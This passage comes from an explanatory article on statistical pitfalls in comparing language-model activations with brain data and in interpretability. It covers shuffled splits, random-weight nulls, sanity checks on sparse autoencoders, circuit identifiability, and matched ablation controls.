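| Adding GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

In the first experiment, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity clearly better than position, length and static embeddings did. In the second, those features did better than GPT2-XL, although they carry almost no information about how words combine.

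The 2026 study got similar results with position, word rate (the number of words in a sentence or time interval) and GloVe, a standard set of static embeddings. On Pereira2018, these three features accounted for over 85 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On the other two datasets, GloVe added nothing, and position and word rate accounted for over 80 percent on one and nearly 100 percent on the other. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4 percent of voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7 percent of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and no region in Blank2014.

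In the original study, an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights reached about 51 percent of the ceiling on average, and Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer's architecture alone makes it somewhat brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation based on sentence position and length. GPT-2 adds a fixed list of numbers to each token according to its position, so sentences at the same position in a passage have similar activations even when the lists are random. The nonlinear function in the first MLP also gives each token's activations a positive average, so their sum over a sentence grows with its length. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98 percent of the variance that the untrained model explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to these two predictors did not significantly improve predictions for any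 voxel, electrode or region.

The brain responses may still be related to language despite this overlap. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, which the researchers who collected the data interpreted as the construction of meaning. But a word's position in the sentence, numbered from one to eight, can predict such a rise whatever causes it. A language model's score on the same data therefore can't show that the model constructs meaning as the brain does.

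### Which earlier conclusions changed

Schrimpf and colleagues argued that the human language system is optimised for prediction, partly because models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of the same models with contiguous splits. Among the 34 models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any dataset. It was significant only when they included two static embedding models, which are poor at predicting both the next word and brain activity.

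The apparent advantage of models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, also disappeared. It had depended partly on representing each sentence by its last token. With that method, left-to-right transformers were significantly better than bidirectional ones in 51 percent of comparisons on Pereira2018, even with contiguous splits. When all the tokens were averaged or summed instead, this fell to less than 10 percent. Once static embeddings were excluded, models that scored well on one dataset did not reliably score well on another. Static embeddings still scored below all the models that use context, as originally found.

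Several later studies used the same datasets and shuffled splits. One found that GPT-2-style models predict brain responses well after training on about as much text as a child hears. But the autocorrelation model, without any text, did as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL, so a high score under shuffled splits is weak evidence about how children learn. Another reported that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes it more brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues did not retest that claim but recommend doing so with contiguous splits.

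### The reply, and studies with better splits

The preprint of the second study had a stronger title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. A researcher in the field responded with a public review, *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), calling the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps. The reviewer mainly worried that readers would "throw the baby out with the bathwater", as some had done after *Cluster failure*. The review lists more than a dozen studies that already used contiguous splits or separate test stories.

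The reviewer also objected that the three datasets are small and unusual, two of which contain isolated sentences or short passages. All the analyses also used voxels chosen with the sentence-nonword localizer. These voxels respond strongly to every sentence, but a brain score depends on differences between sentences, so the localizer may favour simple features such as position.

The published version is more careful. It limits its conclusions to the three datasets and acknowledges the possible effect of the localizer. It also reports that only one of 28 studies on other datasets used shuffled splits. The problem is therefore serious for one influential line of research but not typical of the field.

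Larger studies support some of the original claims. Caucheteux and King reported in 2022 that a model's similarity to the brain depends mainly on how well it predicts words from context. According to the review, they used contiguous splits and had data from about 100 people each for fMRI and MEG. Even if this correlation is real, it doesn't prove that the brain predicts words. Antonello and Huth point out in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) that the middle layers of a language model usually fit brain data best, while the last layers are best at predicting the next word.

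*LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared shuffled and contiguous splits on two collections of fMRI recordings from people listening to long stories. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores, and removing the time points next to each boundary lowered the scores further. On these two datasets and a third, GPT-2 and Pythia predicted responses in the language network better than word rate or static embeddings did. This is good evidence that language models capture more than either feature does. However, the comparison tested each kind of feature separately, so it does not show how much a language model adds to position, word rate and static embeddings combined.

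Shuffling is less of a problem when the stimuli have no natural order. Ryskina and colleagues showed participants sentences, pictures and word clouds in random order. Stimuli shown close together were unrelated in content, so there was no reason to expect a language model to represent them similarly.

Models trained on something other than language provide another control. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. The training task or a large number of units is therefore probably not enough to produce a high score. But protein models also lack word meanings, which static embeddings have, so the gap doesn't show that the brain and the text models combine words in similar ways.

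Two studies from 2026 applied much stricter controls. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required a model to beat the best of several controls, including random features and the model's own activations shifted in time. None of the 414 comparisons passed, but only 35 had a positive raw correlation, so the analysis detected little prediction for the controls to explain away. This test can also miss a small real effect, because the best of several noisy controls tends to score higher than a single control would, just as the maximum statistic gives a higher threshold than a single test.

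*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) describes positive prediction as widespread because 5,541 of 11,232 raw scores were above zero. That is 49 percent, about the share expected if all the true correlations were zero. In a stricter comparison with matched controls, 67 of 432 results passed. Averaged over participants, the gains over a baseline of simple features were −0.027, 0.008 and −0.014 in the three datasets, none distinguishable from zero.

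### Matching groups of units to brain networks

A brain score usually treats a whole layer as one set of predictors. In *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead tried to match groups of units to particular brain networks. (This is not the team that studied massive activations.) They used BERT, three generations of Llama, and fMRI recordings of 59 people listening to the same story. The units were the MLP outputs across all layers, totaling 9,216 in BERT and 131,072 in each Llama model.

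They averaged each unit's activations over the tokens within each fMRI image and applied the standard shape of the blood response. An algorithm then summarised all the units with 64 typical time courses, and they assigned each unit to the time course with the largest weight. Next they used the 64 time courses to predict every voxel in each person. For each time course, a t-test across the 59 people, corrected for the false discovery rate, produced a map of the voxels that followed it. Finally, they compared the maps with a published atlas of 17 brain networks using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two sizes. (An IoU of 0.2 equals a Dice coefficient of one third.)

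The corrected t-test, the atlas and the overlap measure all come from brain imaging, and the researchers applied them to brain maps. The t-test uses noisy measurements from a sample of people, so its p-values have their usual meaning. They support a conclusion about other people hearing this story, but not about other stories (the stimulus-as-fixed-effect problem again). A time course that only followed the speed of speech could also produce a consistent map in all 59 people.

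Units are grouped without an imported threshold. Every unit joins one of the 64 groups, however weak its largest weight, so the existence of groups is not a finding. The researchers fixed the number of groups and the settings that limit how many time courses describe each unit or voxel, using the same values for all four models. They acknowledge that the best number of groups may differ between models.

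The paper describes no test on held-out data, which matters because so many predictors can fit noise. In an ordinary regression on 300 time points, 64 random predictors would explain about 21 percent of the variance in pure noise. The method favors using few predictors, which should reduce this figure, but measuring the reduction would require new data.

The researchers also conclude that more advanced models balance diverse and consistent functions better. They base this partly on the time courses in each model that activate a visual network and deactivate the language network. Correlations between these time courses varied much less in Llama 3 (a standard deviation of 0.02) than in the other models (0.16 to 0.21). But Llama 3 had only three such time courses and therefore only three correlations, which could easily be close together by chance. The other models had six to fifteen correlations.

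## Tests on networks with random weights

An untrained GPT2-XL reached about half of the noise ceiling in the brain-score studies. Researchers can run this control on a language model just by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and repeating the analysis. Brain imaging has no equivalent control for human subjects, because nobody can scan a person whose brain has kept its anatomy but lost everything it learned.

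A random network is a different kind of control from the dead salmon. The salmon's active voxels were all noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons removed them. In a random network, each word changes the activations in the same way every time, so an analysis can find a relation between activations and meaning that is real and repeatable but doesn't come from training. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove this relation, because it isn't due to chance.

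### What to randomise

Researchers can remove all or part of a network's training, depending on the question they want to answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of the following nulls and asks researchers to report which one they used.

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and tokenizer | Does the result need training at all? |
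| All weights random, with the trained mean and variance in each matrix | Also the scale of the weights | Does it need more than the right scale? |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | The trained vector for each token | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block reset | All the other blocks | Does it depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances between inputs | Does it depend on particular units? |
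| Early checkpoint | Training up to that point | When in training did it appear? |
| Labels shuffled | The trained network and its activations | Are activations and labels related at all? |

A null can also be useless for a particular method, as a random rotation of the activations is for ridge regression. If w is the regression's weights on the original activations X, and Q is a random rotation matrix, then the weights Qᵀw give the same predictions on the rotated activations, since (XQ)(Qᵀw) = Xw. Qᵀw also has the same length as w, so the penalty doesn't change, and the regression scores the same on the rotated activations as on the originals. But a functional localizer would select different units after the rotation, so this null suits claims about individual residual stream coordinates.

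Most of these nulls take little compute. Rotating activations or resetting a block takes one forward pass or less, and none of the nulls requires training a new language model. Each random version contributes one value to the null distribution, so under the permutation-test formula, 20 versions are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

A random-weight test compares two different networks, one trained and one random, whereas a permutation test shuffles the labels within a single dataset. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of brain scores, therefore calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". A low p-value in a random-weight test shows that training raised the score above what the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted regression achieve without it, but not which part of training was responsible.

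### Sentiment, grammar and geography

*The Dead Salmons* begins with a deliberately careless analysis of a BERT model with random weights. The analysis averages each layer's activations over the tokens of each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, then correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations had p < 0.05. The analysis includes no correction for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, these weak correlations are not expected to survive one.

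They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. It predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance, even though BERT's weights were random. This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose we ignore the layers and average only the random embeddings e_w of the words in a sentence. If word w occurs c_w times among n words, the average is

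h = (1/n) Σ c_w e_w

and a linear probe with weights v computes

v·h = (1/n) Σ c_w (v·e_w)

The probe gives each word a fixed score, v·e_w, and averages the scores. BERT's embeddings have 768 coordinates, so training can set the scores of up to 768 words independently, for example a low one for "awful" and a high one for "wonderful". Random layers distort the embeddings but don't erase the differences between them.

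The proper test used 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. At the usual 0.05 level, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The gap between trained and random networks widened in the later layers, so training may have had an effect that the test was too weak to detect.

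The second experiment used part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, for the words in 500 sentences. The trained BERT's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the 100 random versions. With 100 versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers, which requires a p-value of about 0.004 or less.

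A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word such as "the" can label it correctly, and random embeddings are enough for that. The other layers of BERT still contain part-of-speech information, but a probe can get about as much of it from an untrained network. The relevant quantity is how much training adds. The researchers suggest that a useful comparison would be a label that the probe can't work out from individual words. For instance, the part of speech of "run" depends on the rest of the sentence.

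Earlier work had found that a linear regression can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name. Some people take this as a sign that models contain a map of the world. In the third experiment, the researchers repeated this test with Pythia-160m, a small open model. They kept the trained embeddings in all 100 random versions and randomised only the layers above, so the test measures what those layers add.

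The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the last few clearly exceeded the null, with a z-score of about 25. Much of the apparent map is therefore already in the embeddings of each name's tokens, and the trained layers add a modest but real amount. The embeddings were themselves trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.45 would remain in a completely random network.

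The z-score of 25 means that the gap is 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. If those scores are almost identical, even a small gap gives a huge z-score. A gap of 0.1 in R² would give a z-score of 25 if the standard deviation were 0.004. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, the 15 values in one null distribution were all 0.9989, 0.9990 or 0.9991. Their standard deviation was smaller than the last decimal place the researchers recorded, so they reported no z-score for that measure.

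### Why shuffling the labels is not enough

If the film-review sentences were independent, shuffling the sentiment labels would have been a valid test, but only of whether the activations are related to sentiment at all. The random BERT's activations are, so it would pass with enough sentences.

Shuffling also fails when the data are smooth. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time and output the solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature along a rod. They trained 36 networks on 12 equations and tested whether the hidden layers represent quantities such as the steepness of the solution. Every quantity passed a permutation test that shuffled its values across the grid of positions and times, with Z above 5.

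As with brain maps, shuffling destroys the smoothness and makes the null distribution too narrow. With the study's 4,000 held-out points, a correlation with a shuffled field has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a correlation of only 0.08 gives Z = 5. Two unrelated smooth fields can easily reach that correlation.

The team instead compared each network with 5 untrained networks and with 15 or 18 networks trained on other equations. A result counted if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null distribution from these networks. The table gives the R² of a linear probe on the last hidden layer. Burgers' equation describes waves that steepen into a shock, and the Korteweg–de Vries equation describes solitary waves in shallow water.

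| Quantity | Trained network | Null, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, steepness | 0.850 | 0.425 |
| Burgers, diffusion term | 0.657 | 0.072 |
| Burgers with a different starting wave, diffusion term | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Korteweg–de Vries, steepness | 0.994 | 0.997 |

In the first six equations, 16 of 25 quantities beat the null with a probe. The other nine would have looked just as convincing as those 16 in a permutation test. The third row comes from a follow-up on three new equations. The team recorded five predictions before the follow-up, and all five were correct, including the prediction that the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not beat the null.

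The last row shows a ceiling effect, because the solution is so smooth that networks trained on other equations, or not trained at all, encode its steepness almost perfectly. The heat equation has the same problem. The network trained on it has an error of only 0.1 percent, but a probe reaches an R² near 1 on every network in the null. As with part-of-speech tags in BERT, the trained network has the information, but the test can't show that it came from training.

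Beating the null is not enough either. One network failed almost completely to solve an equation for a fast-moving wave, but a probe beat the null on three of four quantities, with an R² of only 0.16 to 0.20. One feature of that network had a correlation of 0.96 with the wave's moving coordinate, x − 30t. Since x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, this coordinate depends mostly on t. With the effect of t removed, the correlation was −0.04.

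The null distribution comes from only 20 to 23 networks, several of which learned the same equation from different seeds, so its 95th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores. This hardly matters for the diffusion terms, where the gap is very large, but it makes the closer comparisons uncertain.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most discussed random-weight result concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers use to look for concepts in language models. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Like ICA, it learns without labels, and researchers interpret the latents afterwards. A dictionary can have over 100,000 latents, so researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write an explanation, such as "words about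 measurement". A second step scores how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity on other passages.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. In the largest model, the explanation scores for the randomized and trained versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomized versions scored lower. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a word repeated. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can produce low scores.

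The results depended on how the weights were randomised. Randomised models that kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix were closer to the trained model on several measures than Pythia was before training. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is due to the scale of the weights, which can change greatly during training. A researcher who used only the original starting weights might have attributed to training a difference that depends mostly on scale.

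The researchers suggest two reasons why a random network could yield interpretable latents. The first is that the input is already a sparse mixture. If an activation vector is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. The second is that random layers may make their input sparser. In small experiments, word vectors became easier to describe with a few latents after passing through a random MLP. The researchers do not settle which effect is more important.

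The latents of trained and random networks differed in content. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. A latent that responds only to the word "lock" is easy to explain, and the explanation is easy to check, so the latent can score well without reflecting anything the network learned. The team claims only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that they find nothing more.

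A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for a normal SAE.

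That version is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular concept, but it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with that concept while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. Completely frozen directions are a cleaner null, and they did clearly worse on two measures. They explained 58 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent for a normal SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts.

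However, the frozen version matched the normal SAE on sparse probing, at 0.70. This test picks the single latent that best separates two kinds of text, and some of the 73,728 latents will separate them well by chance. Taking the best of many layer pairs in a similarity study has the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

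*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found similar faults in the metrics by tracking the scores of SAEs during training. With 500 latents removed at a time, scores on two of the standard metrics fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one.

Some measures do separate trained from random networks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. About half of the latents were stable, meaning that at least 95 percent of the other SAEs contained a similar one. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although the explanations of latents could still score well. The share may have fallen because a dictionary of 16,384 latents can't give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000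 tokens its own direction, so each SAE groups the tokens differently.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clear separation between trained and random models without SAEs, using a method that looks for concepts in individual activation coordinates. Its average score was 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions, where 0.5 is chance. Of 175 concepts, the method found none in two of the random models and 11 in the third. Each model had only one random version, so the study can't show how much scores vary from one random version to another.

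### Is a random network a fair comparison?

The results for BERT and SAEs show that published methods can fail tests against random networks. One objection is that these tests are too easy to pass, since a random network can't write a sentence. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that passing is "a low bar", but in some fields the random network scores higher than the trained one. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares pretrained models of brain-wave recordings with random copies, on a 0-to-1 scale where 0.5 is chance. On one dataset, the pretrained model scored 0.79 and the random copy 0.69. On another, the pretrained model scored 0.57 and the random copy 0.67.

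A random network may also differ too much from a trained one to be a good comparison. Its activations can differ in size, in the number of directions they use and in whether a few coordinates have extreme values. Any of these differences could change a score for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. *The Dead Salmons* proposes choosing from the whole family of nulls. Matching the scale of the weights removes one difference, and keeping the embeddings or resetting a single block leaves more of the trained network intact.

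A network trained on something else is an even less strange baseline. The physics study used networks trained on other equations. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* mainly compares models trained on children's stories with models trained on computer code, using the same procedure for both. If the story models predict brain responses better, the general effects of training can't be the reason. This kind of null takes more work to produce than random weights, and it has to fit the claim being tested. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature*, the researchers warn against a "borrowed null". They already knew how much models varied between runs of one kind of fine-tuning, but they trained a new set of models to measure the variation for another kind.

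Other critics would rather improve the methods than test them. Dead Salmons replies that many of the improvements, such as limiting the complexity of probes, cross-validation and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers invented case by case. The SAE studies support a middle position, because the random-weight comparison exposed a weakness in the explanation scores and researchers then found measures that don't share it, such as stability across seeds.

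The team accepts that its framework does not suit exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, or studies of what people understand from an explanation. The framework does apply to tools that researchers judge only by usefulness, because a usefulness benchmark without a null can mislead in the same way.

### When several explanations fit equally well

A correct test can show that an explanation fits a trained network better than it fits a random one, but it can't rule out other explanations that fit just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it, and *The Dead Salmons* argues that most of the common questions in interpretability are not.

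In the paper's tiny example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of units that still produces the behaviour when they set the other units to zero. The table shows the output of the full network and of each possible circuit. The last two columns show the output when the researcher forces one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

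| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network perfectly in the first two columns. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no general rule can break because the two units are interchangeable. More data wouldn't help, since X has no other values. The last two columns settle the question, because only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column.

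Ablation can also miss units that matter. In the example, setting A to zero doesn't change the output because B takes over, so a researcher who ablated only A would wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Researchers have found such backup pathways in real language models. If a localizer study ablates the units it selected and finds little damage, those units may still matter but have substitutes.

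SAEs have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only about 30 percent of their latents. Both SAEs could beat a random-weight null, so the test would give no reason to prefer either one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents rarely reappeared individually with another seed, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time, so they are not simply noise. The team reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 true features all lay in one plane. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, so each SAE found the plane but represented it with different directions. In the physics networks, the dictionary directions of two SAEs matched hardly better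 than random ones (a cosine of 0.27 against 0.26), yet each latent had a counterpart that was active in nearly the same places, with a correlation above 0.8. A latent's direction can therefore differ between SAEs without invalidating a claim about where it is active.

Dead Salmons proposes reporting all the explanations that fit, in this case "A, B or both", until an experiment rules some out. Researchers who believe that a network runs one true algorithm may object, but the paper points out that they too need evidence that singles it out. In the two-unit network, the interventions that would separate the candidates were obvious. In a large network, backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, and the paper describes finding the right interventions there as an open problem.

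## How to set thresholds for a language model

A cutoff from brain imaging rarely means the same thing in a language model, but a researcher can usually calculate a new one from the model's own activations. The researcher first decides what to claim, because the claim determines which test is suitable.

1. Write down the claim and what it should generalise to. "These units respond more to sentences than to nonword lists" and "training created these units" need different tests.
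2. Name the sample. It may consist of texts, prompts, generated answers or training runs with different seeds. If the data cover every case of interest, no test is needed, only effect sizes.
3. Choose a null that removes the claimed effect and leaves everything else in place. Shuffled condition labels suit the claim about responses, and random weights suit the claim about training.
4. Shuffle whole texts, not tokens, because tokens from one text are not independent. If each nonword list matches a particular sentence, swap labels only within those pairs.
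5. Apply the null to the number that the paper will report. If that number is the best score among 32 layers, every shuffle must also search all 32 layers and keep the best.
6. Report an effect size, and show the results at several cutoffs.
7. Confirm the result on texts that played no part in selecting the units.
8. If the claim is about what the units do, ablate them and compare the damage with that from control sets matched for number, layer and activation size.

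*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems: estimates that vary with the data or the seed, explanations that fit badly, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurements that don't match the claim. The procedure limits random error and matches the measurement to the claim, and reporting an effect size shows when an explanation fits badly. Researchers can't use any threshold to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

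### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs 240 sentences and 240 nonword lists through a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units and computes a one-sided t-value for each of the 131,072 units. The t-values form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 4.5. If no unit distinguished the two kinds of text, the standard deviation would be about 1.

The top 1 percent contains 1,310 units, and the lowest t-value among them is 10.5. The Bonferroni level is 0.05/131,072, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to t = 5.0. For the maximum statistic, the researcher shuffles the labels of the 480 texts 999 times and records the largest t-value each time. About 5 percent of these maxima exceed 4.5, so the threshold is 4.5. It is lower than Bonferroni's because a residual stream coordinate keeps much of its value from one layer to the next. The 131,072 tests are therefore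 equivalent to about 12,000 independent ones.

Finally, the researcher repeats the analysis on 20 copies of the model with random weights. Units in the random networks have no counterparts in the trained one, so the researcher takes the largest t-value across all 20, which is 15.

| Rule | Cutoff (t) | Smallest effect (d) | Units | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 10.5 | 0.96 | 1,310 | None by itself; it fixes the size of a set for ablation |
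| Bonferroni | 5.0 | 0.46 | 17,500 | These units would also respond more to other sentences of this kind, in this network |
| Maximum statistic, shuffled labels | 4.5 | 0.41 | 20,800 | The same, without assuming a formula for the null distribution |
| Largest value in 20 random networks | 15 | 1.37 | 56 | Training produced units more selective than any in the untrained networks |

Here the percentage rule is stricter than both significance tests, which 13 to 16 percent of the network passes. Even more units, about 41,000, would pass if the false discovery rate were controlled at 5 percent. With 10,000 texts of each kind, about 56,000 units would pass the Bonferroni threshold, while the top 1 percent would still contain 1,310.

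None of the four cutoffs marks the edge of a language network. A table over several cutoffs is more informative, especially next to a typical random network, whose t-values in this example have a standard deviation of 3:

| Cutoff (t) | Smallest effect (d) | Units, trained | Units, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.41 | 20,800 | 8,800 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 7,900 | 1,300 |
| 10.5 | 0.96 | 1,310 | 30 |
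| 15 | 1.37 | 56 | 0 |

At the lowest cutoff, an untrained network has 42 percent as many selective units as the trained one, probably because sentences and nonword lists contain different tokens. The effect of training is much clearer among strongly selective units. A paper that reported only the 20,800 significant units would not show this difference.

The researcher should then measure the selected units on new texts, because selection exaggerates their effects. In this example, the t-values have a variance of 4.5² = 20.25, and noise contributes 1 of that, so the average effect should shrink by about 5 percent. If the t-values had a standard deviation of only 1.5, noise would contribute 1 of 2.25 and the effect would shrink by 44 percent.

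### Matched controls for ablation

A large t-value doesn't show that the model uses a unit, so ablation is needed to support a claim about function. If 90 of the 1,310 selected units are in layer 20, every control set should also have 90 units there, with similar average activation sizes. Some units may have no match, such as a residual stream coordinate a thousand times larger than the others. If the selected set includes one, the researcher can run the ablation with and without it and report both results.

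In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models that process audio whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. They selected the 0.5 percent of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between the two groups, separately for each answer, model and type of input, which gave 24 sets. They compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. For seven of the 24 sets, ablation changed the answers significantly more than it did for the random sets. Ablating one set in the model Kimi-Audio reversed 88 percent of the correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16 percent for random sets.

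A further test compared the eight sets with the largest effects against controls that also matched them in how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Six of the eight still had significantly larger effects than these controls. The four strongest sets did not change the models' answers about the speaker's gender, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for their effects.

A further test shows why the claim has to be chosen before the threshold. A simple classifier could diagnose impairment from the selected neurons' activations, but it did about as well with random neurons. The selected neurons had unusual influence over the answer but did not hold unusually much information about the diagnosis.

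Matching on activation size can also strengthen a positive result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each latent that responds to a single token with five random latents of similar activation size at the same positions. Ablating the single-token latents did more damage even in the quarter with the weakest activations. The rank-biserial correlation, an effect size that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.27 to 0.43 in that quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest. These effect sizes are more useful than the overall p-value of less than 10⁻⁹⁴, which partly reflects the thousands of pairs in the test.

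One set of random controls is not enough, because results can vary widely between sets. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) uses ten random seeds, each time ablating the same number of attention heads as were selected, from the same layers. For one task in a Pythia model, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points. The controls lowered it by 21 points on average, but individual sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, so a single control could have made the selected heads look either much more or much less important than random ones. The selected heads were concentrated in the first layer, where removing nearly any group of heads can be harmful. The paper also reports ratios of selected to random damage, such as 34 to 1, but a ratio is unstable when the average control effect is only half a point, a problem that researchers can avoid by showing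 every control value.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a more basic error in an existing program for ablating attention heads in GPT-2. The program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The correct method zeroes a head before the mixing. Across 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

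Huang used half of a set of word-copying prompts to select five heads and the other half to test them. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 matched draws reached 0.41, so p = 1/1,001. Log-probability was a better measure than accuracy here. The model answered 99.5 percent of the copying prompts correctly, and ablating a head can make the correct word much less probable without changing the model's first choice. On the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison, accuracy was already zero, so it could not fall.

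The evidence did not support the claim that these heads serve copying in particular. Their advantage on copying over arithmetic had p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance. Similarly, when Tsvilodub and colleagues ablated their theory of mind units, scores on general language tests did not credibly fall, but the model got worse at tracking objects in a story by about as much as it got worse at reasoning about beliefs. A test on one unrelated task is therefore weak evidence of specificity.

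The value used to replace a component's activation also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice for a component whose activation is rarely near zero, and repeats its main experiments with average activations instead. Researchers can also count how often the same unit appears for different contrasts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit in the top 1 percent for all 67 grammatical phenomena, but one unit in Gemma appeared for 52 of them and is therefore unlikely to specialize in any one rule.

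### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit is a larger claim than a list of units, because it includes the connections between them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for circuits whose parts are edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. (This is a different group from the one that disputed the calibration of similarity scores.) Three of the tests are strict:

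- Equivalence: on random inputs, the circuit and the full model should each do better about half the time, within 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. A permutation test checks this.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit. They use a Bonferroni correction across edges.

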